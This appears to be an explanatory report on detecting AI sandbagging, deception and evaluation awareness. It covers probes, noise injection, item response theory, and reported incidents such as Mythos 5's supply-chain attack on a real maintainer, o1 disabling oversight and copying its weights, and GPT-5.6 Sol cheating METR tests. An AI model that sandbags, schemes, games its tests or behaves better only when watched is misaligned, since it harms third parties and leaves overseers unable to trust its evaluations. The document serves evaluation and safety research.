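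An AI judge that read the models' reasoning did much better, at 82 per cent, but Cooney and colleagues had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie. They also rechecked a well-known result from 2025, in which a probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies while flagging 1 per cent of honest answers. After they corrected how the threshold was set, it caught 73.2 per cent of lies.

Larger probes with more varied training data have since done well at catching other forms of deception. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts. They report an AUC of 98.7 per cent on a test in which agents secretly worked on a harmful side task, which means a probe had a 98.7 per cent chance of scoring a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one.

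The same kind of probe was weakest on a model that deliberately underperformed at maths. The researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden goal and used the probe to try to distinguish its false denials from its true ones. The AUC was only 63 per cent. At a threshold that flagged no more than 2 per cent of honest answers, the probe caught 13 of 282 lies.

When the researchers put an example of the hidden behaviour in the model's context, the AUC rose to 93 per cent. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not have believed it was sandbagging until it saw the example. In that case, its denials weren't lies, and the probe correctly didn't flag them. This explanation doesn't help a safety evaluator much, because the model's maths score is too low whether or not it believes its own denial.

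Researchers are also trying to detect sandbagging from a model's internal activity without training a lie detector. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a strong anomaly in a model that answered multiple-choice questions almost at random unless its prompt contained a trigger. The method flagged the problem without anyone reading large numbers of answers, although this was a single model with a known flaw. After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into features that people can label. Some features in the two sandbaggers looked suspicious, such as one for acknowledging possibly incorrect information. But the most active feature in the honest base model was for explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, even though the tests had prompted no explicit refusals, and a blue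 team could easily have mistaken that for sandbagging too.

### Adding noise

If sandbagging depends on a more delicate mechanism than the ability it hides, slightly damaging the model could improve its score. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this by adding small random numbers to models' weights. They started with no noise, increased it in 100 steps, and repeated the process with five sets of random numbers. They then calculated an improvement ratio:

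improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

A model whose score rises from 40 to 60 per cent has a ratio of 1.5. A model that isn't deliberately underperforming should get worse as the noise increases, though picking the best of many runs can give it a ratio slightly above 1 by chance.

In all 17 combinations of model and test that the researchers analysed, noise raised the scores of models they had told to sandbag. Across the whole study, the ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for models that were trying and from 1.18 to 10.3 for sandbaggers. A simple classifier that used only the ratio was right 96.2 per cent of the time on models it had not been trained on.

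The researchers also tested Mistral Large without telling it to sandbag. They asked it to do its best, but it came across a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. It got 66.6 per cent of 30 simple maths problems right. Two noisy versions got all 30 right, and their reasoning no longer mentioned the note. Here, though, someone reading the transcripts could have caught the sandbagging without the noise test, because the original model had written that it would give a wrong answer to protect its deployment.

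The results were much weaker in the auditing game. When Taylor and colleagues added noise to Cedar and Oak after the game, the average ratio of the new score to the original was 1.094 on tasks where the models had sandbagged and 1.038 where they had performed well. A model that started at 60 per cent would score 65.6 per cent at the first ratio and 62.3 per cent at the second. The averages differed significantly, but individual results overlapped too much to identify a sandbagger reliably. Models told to sandbag had typically shown a ratio of about 2, so those earlier results probably made the method look better than it is.

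Adding noise can produce both false positives and false negatives. An honest model that evaluators have elicited poorly may improve by chance when noise changes its behaviour, and so appear to have been sandbagging. When a model is sandbagging, its score won't rise if the noise destroys the ability before it disrupts the sandbagging. Tice and colleagues warn that this may happen on harder tests, where the ability may be more fragile. Long agent tasks are also expensive to repeat at many noise levels.

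### Indirect evidence

Even without a reliable detector, a developer can argue that sandbagging is unlikely. Clymer's essay for Redwood Research proposes three kinds of evidence: the model can't work out how to sandbag, its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and its pattern of right and wrong answers looks normal.

Clymer wrote in 2025 that models were barely able to reason about when a low score would help them, and probably couldn't do it reliably. Developers can no longer rely much on this limitation, because Mistral Large had already reasoned that way after seeing the note. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the AI Security Institute has found that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted, but it had no evidence that they do so spontaneously. The argument therefore has to rest on a model's propensity to sandbag.

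*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to study deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, without knowing the model's true ability. Researchers give the model harmless data-analysis questions but tell it that some of its capabilities will be removed if it scores well. If the model does worse when it believes this, it has a propensity to sandbag. The result doesn't show whether it is sandbagging on any other test.

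Evaluators can easily look for breaks in a trend, but the breaks are hard to interpret. Suppose a developer's last three models scored 30, 42 and 54 per cent on a hacking test, and the next scores 50 when the trend predicts 66. Sandbagging would explain the shortfall, but so would less training on code or a faulty tool. Clymer thinks it would be hard for a model to keep its scores on a smooth curve, especially when models first begin to sandbag. But he also notes that many capabilities improve unpredictably, so a break in the trend may be only weak evidence of sandbagging.

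The pattern of answers can be more informative, because it is odd for a model to fail easy questions and pass hard ones. Clymer argues that if a model sandbags on a few tasks, those results stand out, and if it sandbags on many, ordinary training is likely to correct it. The argument is weaker for abilities that nobody knows how to predict, such as a model's ability to manipulate its own activations to fool a probe.

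Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured how much such patterns reveal. They used a standard formula from educational testing:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a = 1 for both questions, a model with θ = 1 has a 95 per cent chance of passing an easy question with b = −2 and a 12 per cent chance of passing a hard one with b = 3. The chance that it passes the easy one and fails the hard one is 84 per cent, while the chance that it fails the easy one and passes the hard one is about 0.6 per cent. One such reversal proves little, but many would be grounds to suspect deliberate underperformance.

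The researchers told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout a test or on only part of it. At a setting that flagged 10 per cent of normal models, the method caught 90 to 97 per cent of models that changed their behaviour on only part of the test. It caught only 35 per cent of those that changed it on every question, because they looked like normal models with a different overall score. Comparing each model with its earlier results caught 84 per cent of this second group. That comparison requires earlier honest results, which do not exist for a new model or one that has always sandbagged.

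These figures come from a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, so the models were disguising their usual behaviour rather than hiding a skill. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also caution that a model trained to hold back might be harder to catch than one prompted to do so.

On multiple-choice tests, a very low score can itself be suspicious. With 100 questions and four options each, a model that guesses will get between 17 and 33 right about 95 per cent of the time. If it gets only 10, it may know the answers and be avoiding them. Clinicians use the same reasoning to identify patients who exaggerate memory problems. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. A score near chance therefore doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance. Even a score well below chance could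 come from a scorer that fails to read valid answers.

### How far to trust a positive result

Even a fairly accurate detector will mostly flag honest models if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models (5 per cent) sandbag, and a detector catches 80 per cent of sandbaggers but wrongly flags 20 per cent of honest models. It flags 40 sandbaggers and 190 honest models, so only about 17 per cent of flagged models are sandbaggers. A clear result is more informative, because only 10 of the 770 unflagged models, or 1.3 per cent, are sandbaggers.

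If the same detector were used in the auditing game, where two of the five models were sandbaggers, 73 per cent of the models it flagged would be sandbagging. If only 1 per cent of real models sandbag, the figure falls to about 4 per cent. Nobody knows the true rate, so a developer can't use a detector's results in a game to work out how likely a flagged model is to be sandbagging.

A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would flag 32 of the 40 sandbaggers and 38 of the 190 honest models that the first test flagged, which raises the chance that a model flagged twice is sandbagging to 46 per cent. But requiring both flags would miss 18 of the 50 sandbaggers. The tests may also make the same mistakes, as when an honest model's strange phrasing misleads both a probe and a person reading the transcript.

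A 17 per cent chance that a model is sandbagging is enough to justify training it on a good demonstration and testing it again, though not enough to conclude that it is sandbagging. If it was not, the developer has wasted one training run.

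## Testing for deceptive behaviour directly

Evaluators can also test for deceptive behaviour in general. They put the model in situations where it could gain something by misleading people, and count how often it misleads them. This propensity test gives a rate for the kind of situation tested, such as false reports in 6 per cent of runs.

### How evaluators build a propensity test

Suppose a company asks a model to fix a program and report whether all the automatic tests pass. Evaluators have planted two tests that contradict each other, so no honest repair can pass both. The model has a goal it can't reach honestly, but it has an opportunity to fake success because it can edit the test files. Software records every command the model runs and the report it submits. If the model deletes one of the tests and reports that everything passes, the evaluators count the run as deceptive. Twelve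 such runs in 200 give a rate of 6 per cent.

The model might have made some of those false reports by mistake, so the evaluators run the same job another 200 times without the contradiction for comparison. If the model makes false reports in 10 of those runs, most of the original 12 were probably mistakes. If it makes none, the impossible goal probably contributed to the original 12 false reports.

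Scoring is hard because a convincing lie looks like an honest report. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tasks that a model can pass by cheating. The model's accounts of its work were so convincing that peralice at first suspected the automatic grader of false alarms. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, in a way that changed what the solution did.

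### Whether a model is able to deceive

The best-known early experiments come from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that developers or users did not intend. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues put models in six scenarios. Typically, a model received a goal, then found a document showing that its developers would get in the way, and had some means of interfering with them. Five models schemed in at least one scenario. According to OpenAI's system card for one of them, o1, the model tried to switch off an oversight mechanism in 5 per cent of runs and to copy what it took to be its own weights in 2 per cent. Once it had schemed, it kept up the deception in more than 85 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions.

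All these models are now obsolete, and many of the prompts told them to pursue the goal at all costs. Deception under that instruction shows that a model can deceive people, but not that it would in ordinary use. Some models occasionally schemed without the strong wording, which is better evidence of a propensity to scheme.

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose to test ability. They used five tasks to measure whether a model can get around oversight, and eleven to measure whether it can work out facts about itself and its surroundings and use them to reach a goal. They reasoned that a model that fails these tasks is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. None of the models they tested in 2025 showed what they considered concerning levels of either ability.

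That argument depends on elicitation as much as a hacking test does, because a model could also fail due to a poor scaffold or sandbagging. The conclusion also becomes outdated as models improve. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro stated that the model solved three of the situational-awareness tasks almost every time, which no earlier model had done consistently.

How much deception goes unnoticed depends on both a model's propensity to deceive and its ability to do so. If a model tries to deceive users in 2 per cent of cases and gets away with it one time in ten, undetected deception occurs in 0.2 per cent of cases. For a later model with the same propensity that succeeds nine times in ten, the figure would be 1.8 per cent, but a propensity test would give both models the same result.

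### Training a model to deceive less

Training can quickly change a model's propensities. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two OpenAI models to consider written principles against covert action before acting. They defined covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Across more than 180 test environments that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert action fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

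Some of the thirtyfold reduction may have come from the models learning to recognise tests, rather than learning to be honest. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn described evidence that recognition affected their behaviour in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers removed a model's reasoning about being tested from runs that contained it, and decreased when they inserted such reasoning, copied from the model's other runs, into runs that had none. So at least part of the models' good conduct depended on the belief that someone was testing them.

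### A formula for propensity

Evaluators can't use a rate from one set of scenarios to predict what a model will do on a different task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a way to make such predictions by extending item response theory, the statistical model behind the formula for spotting odd patterns of right and wrong answers. The standard model assumes that more ability always improves the chance of success, but too much of a propensity can do as much harm as too little.

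Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth the most on average, at $15. An overcautious model takes the $10, while a reckless one tries for the $500, a gamble worth only $5 on average. Each task therefore has an ideal band for the propensity, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

chance of success = σ(k(θ − l)) × σ(k(u − θ)) / σ(kr)²

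Here θ is the strength of the model's propensity, r is half the width of the band, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The chance of success falls at the edges of the band with a steepness set by k = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where a is a baseline steepness, so narrower bands have sharper edges. Dividing by σ(kr)² makes the chance of success 1 in the middle of the band.

In the gambling example, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. If a = 1, k is about 1.65. A model at −1, the middle of the band, is certain to choose well. The chance of choosing well falls to 54 per cent at the upper limit of 1 and to 4 per cent at 3. If the upper limit is so high that no model can exceed it, the formula reduces to the ordinary one for ability.

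To estimate θ, the researchers had GPT-4.1 assign a band to each question, then looked for the value that best fitted a model's right and wrong answers. They also checked whether propensities help predict 12 models' results on six public benchmarks. They compared a predictor that used ratings of 18 abilities each question requires with one that also used ratings for three propensities. On benchmarks the predictors had not seen, adding propensities raised the AUC by an average of 0.019 and helped for 10 of the 12 models. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015 and not statistically significant.

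The improvement is small, and the study tests four traits other than deception: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a habit of answering questions beyond one's knowledge. The formula also gives each model a single value of θ, so it can't describe a model that is honest only when it thinks people are watching, unless researchers estimate θ separately for each condition.

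### What a test with no deception rules out

Suppose a model deceives nobody in 1,000 runs. Like a string of failed attempts at a task, this doesn't prove that the true rate, p, is zero. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest rate that fits the result is the one at which n independent runs would contain no deception only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 runs, the limit p is about 0.3 per cent. If people use the model ten million times, that rate would mean 30,000 deceptions. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without any deception. Evaluators could afford that many short conversations, but at $10 a run, roughly what AISI's long hacking attempts cost, three million runs would cost $30 million.

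The runs also have to be independent. If evaluators run each of 100 scenarios ten times, and the scenario alone determines whether the model deceives, they have only 100 independent observations, and the limit rises to 3 per cent.

The calculation's most important assumption is that the tests resemble real use, and evaluation awareness can make that false even when the tasks are identical. A model might recognise 99 per cent of tests and always behave well in them, but deceive people 5 per cent of the time in the other tests and in real use. About ten of the 1,000 runs would then show how it behaves in real use, and there is a 60 per cent chance that none of them would contain a deception. If none does, the evaluators would conclude that ten million uses will produce at most 30,000 deceptions, when the true number is 500,000.

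### When a model recognises the test

Real models react to tests in more complicated ways than this imaginary one. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already affected the results of behavioural tests. But this awareness doesn't always make a model look better.

OpenAI found the opposite when it compared tests with real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. A model that thinks it is taking a test of persistence might, for instance, push past a warning it would heed in real work.

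The researchers then changed what they told the models. Telling the agent only that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective and telling it a false one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. The effect depends on what the model thinks the evaluators want, so an evaluator can't correct a score just by counting how often a model mentions being tested.

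The experiment by peralice fits this pattern. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to one task cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. The earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. The line reveals both that the model is being evaluated and roughly what is being measured. The experiment took only a couple of days and the researcher calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is too large to ignore. It may understate the effect, since the model could have suspected a test in some of the runs without the added line.

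Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness inside the model as well as in its written reasoning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical post, reports Anthropic's figures. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a review of the model's internal activity linked treating the situation as a test to a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the choices changed, or by how much. This omission is serious because the same 43 per cent could come from a model that behaves slightly more carefully in tests or from one that hides its worst conduct.

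The problem extends to Chinese models. In June 2026, Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, reported that several of them recognise safety tests and adjust their behaviour. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent on the lab's measure of evaluation awareness. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from near zero to almost the American level within a few months. Evaluators therefore can't assume that last year's scenarios still seem real to this year's models.

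Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, watching what models do outside tests, or training models to behave the same way in both. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training achieved this, a model's awareness of being tested would no longer distort the results, but developers would still need to compare tests with real use to confirm it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, simulations of deployment, and audits in which people or models actively look for bad behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen write that the company is also starting to track the gap between tests and real use directly.

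### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI obtained a record of serious misconduct that it had not set out to test for. It was measuring the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as it normally did then, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

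In the worst run, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on. It submitted malicious code to an unrelated project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The immediate victim of the deception was an outsider rather than a developer or user, but the model also wrongly concluded in its reasoning that its target was part of the simulation.

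In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run in a simulation without internet access to find out how much of the model's behaviour that false belief explained. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it what an attack would do and whether the task allowed one.

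After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models compared also often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would hurt real people. The result depended partly on the question, as only three models showed a clear gap between answers and conduct when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

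Asking a model about its behaviour is therefore a poor substitute for observing it on tasks. A model can recognise an action as harmful when asked about it directly, yet take the same action during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about that training to confirm this.

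They also say that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". For example, the model found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant among the maintainer's files and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. Every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the model continue with its plan. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than any other model, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so lack of ability does not explain them.

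The researchers then checked whether the incident was a fluke. They placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a clearly stated target, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than the target. The table also gives the main reason that appeared in each model's reasoning when it held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for holding back |
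|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly found or expected obstacles. GPT-5.5's rate might rise if conditions were easier or the model were more skilled, so low capability can make a model look well behaved. Neither score shows what a person could get the model to do by deliberately trying.

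The low scores of the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), but the later models did so much more often. The researchers can't tell how much of the difference in scores is due to real improvement and how much is due to the models recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more readily than it would on the real internet, because it stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated.

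A model that thinks its victims are fictional may behave worse in a test than in real use, and one that thinks evaluators are judging its conduct may behave better. After the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues advised evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model says its surroundings are simulated, which Mythos 5 also said while it was attacking a real person.

### Are the scenarios too contrived?

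Some researchers doubt that scheming experiments show what their designers think they show. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues compare these experiments with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and readily interpreted an ape's signs as they would a person's. Later analysis of recordings of one chimpanzee, Nim, suggested that many of his apparent sentences copied his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has the same weaknesses and lacks a clear theory of what scheming is.

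The comparison applies most directly to scenarios in which testers give a model a goal, a memo about its own replacement and the means to prevent it. Language models are trained on many stories that begin this way, and the model may be continuing the story. If so, saying that it "wants" or "schemes" attributes a lasting motive to it on the evidence of one prompt. A transcript chosen because it is striking also does not show how often such behaviour occurs, or whether the model would have done the same without the memo.

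Designers of these scenarios can reply that they are looking for behaviour that is possible, much as an engineer tests a bridge with loads heavier than its normal traffic. Anthropic describes its simulations from summer 2026 as a record of what its researchers found when they actively looked for misbehaviour in models from six developers. This is a fair defence of the experiments as a source of warnings, but it doesn't justify treating their results as estimates of how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

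A better reply is that similar conduct has occurred outside such scenarios. The Mythos 5 exercise wasn't designed to tempt the model into deceiving a maintainer, and the model targeted real people. Anthropic's researchers also cite an agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib after he rejected its code, although that was an attempt at coercion rather than deception. If models also misbehave during routine technical work, a story-like prompt can't be the whole explanation.

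The criticism of human-like interpretations still applies to analyses of such incidents. "Motivated reasoning" is a term from human psychology, and Järviniemi and colleagues concede that the model's motives are difficult to analyse. But they support the term by counting invalid arguments, comparing the model with others, and varying what it knew across runs. Their results would matter even to an evaluator who rejected the term, because the model's errors consistently favoured continuing an attack.

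## When a test cannot show the limit of a model's ability

A model's failure on a test shows that the risk is limited only if the danger requires the ability tested. Suppose a developer worries that a model could break into company networks, and tests whether it can find unknown flaws in software. The model finds none. But an attacker can also break in with a stolen password or a known flaw that the company hasn't patched. The model may be good at using both, and better elicitation on the original test wouldn't reveal that.

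A perfect score puts no upper limit on the risk a model poses. If a model solves all 40 tasks in a test, the evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that it would solve at least 93 per cent of similar tasks, but the score doesn't show how it would do on much harder ones.

*Declare and Justify*, a 2024 paper by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, lists the assumptions behind such arguments. Evaluators who conclude from tests that a current model is safe assume that they have considered every serious way it could cause harm, that a model that fails the proxy tasks can't do the real ones, and that their elicitation was adequate. If they also make forecasts about future models, they assume that each dangerous ability depends on a simpler one that their tests will detect first. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators can't currently justify many of these assumptions, and that regulators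 should halt development when a developer fails to do so. Few companies would accept that rule, but the list is still useful because it shows that adequate elicitation is only one of the assumptions. Even if a developer draws out everything a model can do on a set of tasks, those may be the wrong tasks.

Models can do much worse at real work than their test scores suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that models could manage, as predicted from their test scores, with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the predicted lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

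In both comparisons, models looked more capable in tests than they were at work. An evaluator who wants an upper bound can tolerate an error in that direction, but can't assume other tests will err the same way. Office work is full of vague requests and results that are hard to judge, and most tests leave these out. Breaking into a computer has a clear goal and an obvious sign of success, so a test with those features may not exaggerate a model's hacking ability at all.

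### Tests that are too easy

METR's best-known measure is a time horizon like AISI's, but for software tasks and with a success rate of 50 per cent instead of 80. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and s is how steeply the chance of success falls each time tasks double in length. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent.

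The curve is reliable only if the test includes tasks that the model usually fails. Suppose evaluators use 20 one-hour tasks and 20 four-hour tasks, and the model solves 18 of the first and 15 of the second. The curve through those results falls to 50 per cent at 16 hours. If the model had solved one more four-hour task, the estimate would be 43 hours, and with two more, about 720 hours. The test has no tasks longer than four hours, so the estimate depends on the slope between two high scores, which a single lucky run can change greatly.

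By March 2026, METR's own tasks could barely show the limit of a model's ability. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the test had few very long tasks and that the human times for those were more often guesses than measurements.

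In June, METR (2026) tried to get a quick upper bound on the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a separate open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. But these weaknesses didn't show the limit of its ability, and METR reported that it couldn't set an upper bound without more hard tasks.

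METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The results were consistent with a model roughly on the existing trend, and a small amount of information from Anthropic supported the same conclusion. The judgement may well be right, but it depends on the trend and on Anthropic's information, because the 38 tasks could not have ruled out a much stronger model.

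More long tasks would help, but the time horizon would still be less exact than it looks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 12 hours could be anything from 5 to 28 hours. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

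The same proportional increase in time horizon can also require very different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's measure is good evidence that models are improving quickly, but weak evidence of how close any one model is to a capability threshold.

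### When the model cheats

The evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also in June, failed for another reason. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, it used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

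METR normally counts cheating as failure. Under that rule, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. When METR counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, some of the most informative long tasks had no data left, and the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

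In an invented example, a model attempts 20 one-hour tasks and 20 sixteen-hour tasks. On the one-hour tasks, it succeeds without cheating 16 times, cheats twice and fails twice. On the sixteen-hour tasks, it succeeds without cheating 4 times, cheats 12 times and fails 4 times. The last column applies METR's formula to each pair of scores.

| How evaluators count cheating | One-hour tasks | Sixteen-hour tasks | Time horizon |
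|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 4 hours |
| Not at all | 16 of 18 (89%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 16 hours |
| As success | 18 of 20 (90%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | About 1,800 hours |

Counting cheating as success makes the score too high if the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting it as failure makes the score too low if it could have. On the long tasks, the model might have succeeded honestly in none of the 12 runs in which it cheated, or in all of them, so its true score is anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. Discarding those runs gives 50 per cent, which is a fair estimate only if the model cheats as readily on tasks it could do as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining tasks are the easier ones and 50 per cent is too high. Any cheating that the evaluators don't notice raises all three scores.

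The best remedy is to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. METR thinks task wording and scaffold prompts also affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might help. For some risks, the cheating is itself evidence. A model that extracts hidden source code, for example, has shown some hacking ability, whether or not it could have written the program.

METR concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. As with Mythos 5, METR relied on evidence from outside its own test, here the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared. It was also somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would detect worse tendencies. METR would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might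 have learned to avoid detection. Its test scores would also be harder to trust, because evaluators can't correct for cheating they don't see.

### Longer tasks and harder judgements

In November, METR extended its tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) assessed public models on abilities that could speed up AI research, which they describe in the full title as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR still rates tasks by how long they take people, but it added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work.

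*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. If a 40-hour task challenges a model today, evaluators will need a 400-hour task next year, and to measure its difficulty they would have to pay several experts to spend ten weeks on it. They can estimate the time instead, but then the difficulty scale depends on guesses for the tasks needed to test the newest models.

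The models did worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Evaluators can learn more about the models' limits from these failures than from another success on a programming task, at least if AI research requires that kind of judgement. But the failures are harder to check, because an automatic scorer can grade thousands of repairs, while only experienced researchers can say whether a proposed evaluation is useful, and they may disagree. Without an automatic score, evaluators also can't easily use reinforcement learning to find out whether the model could do better.

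### When a safeguard looks like inability

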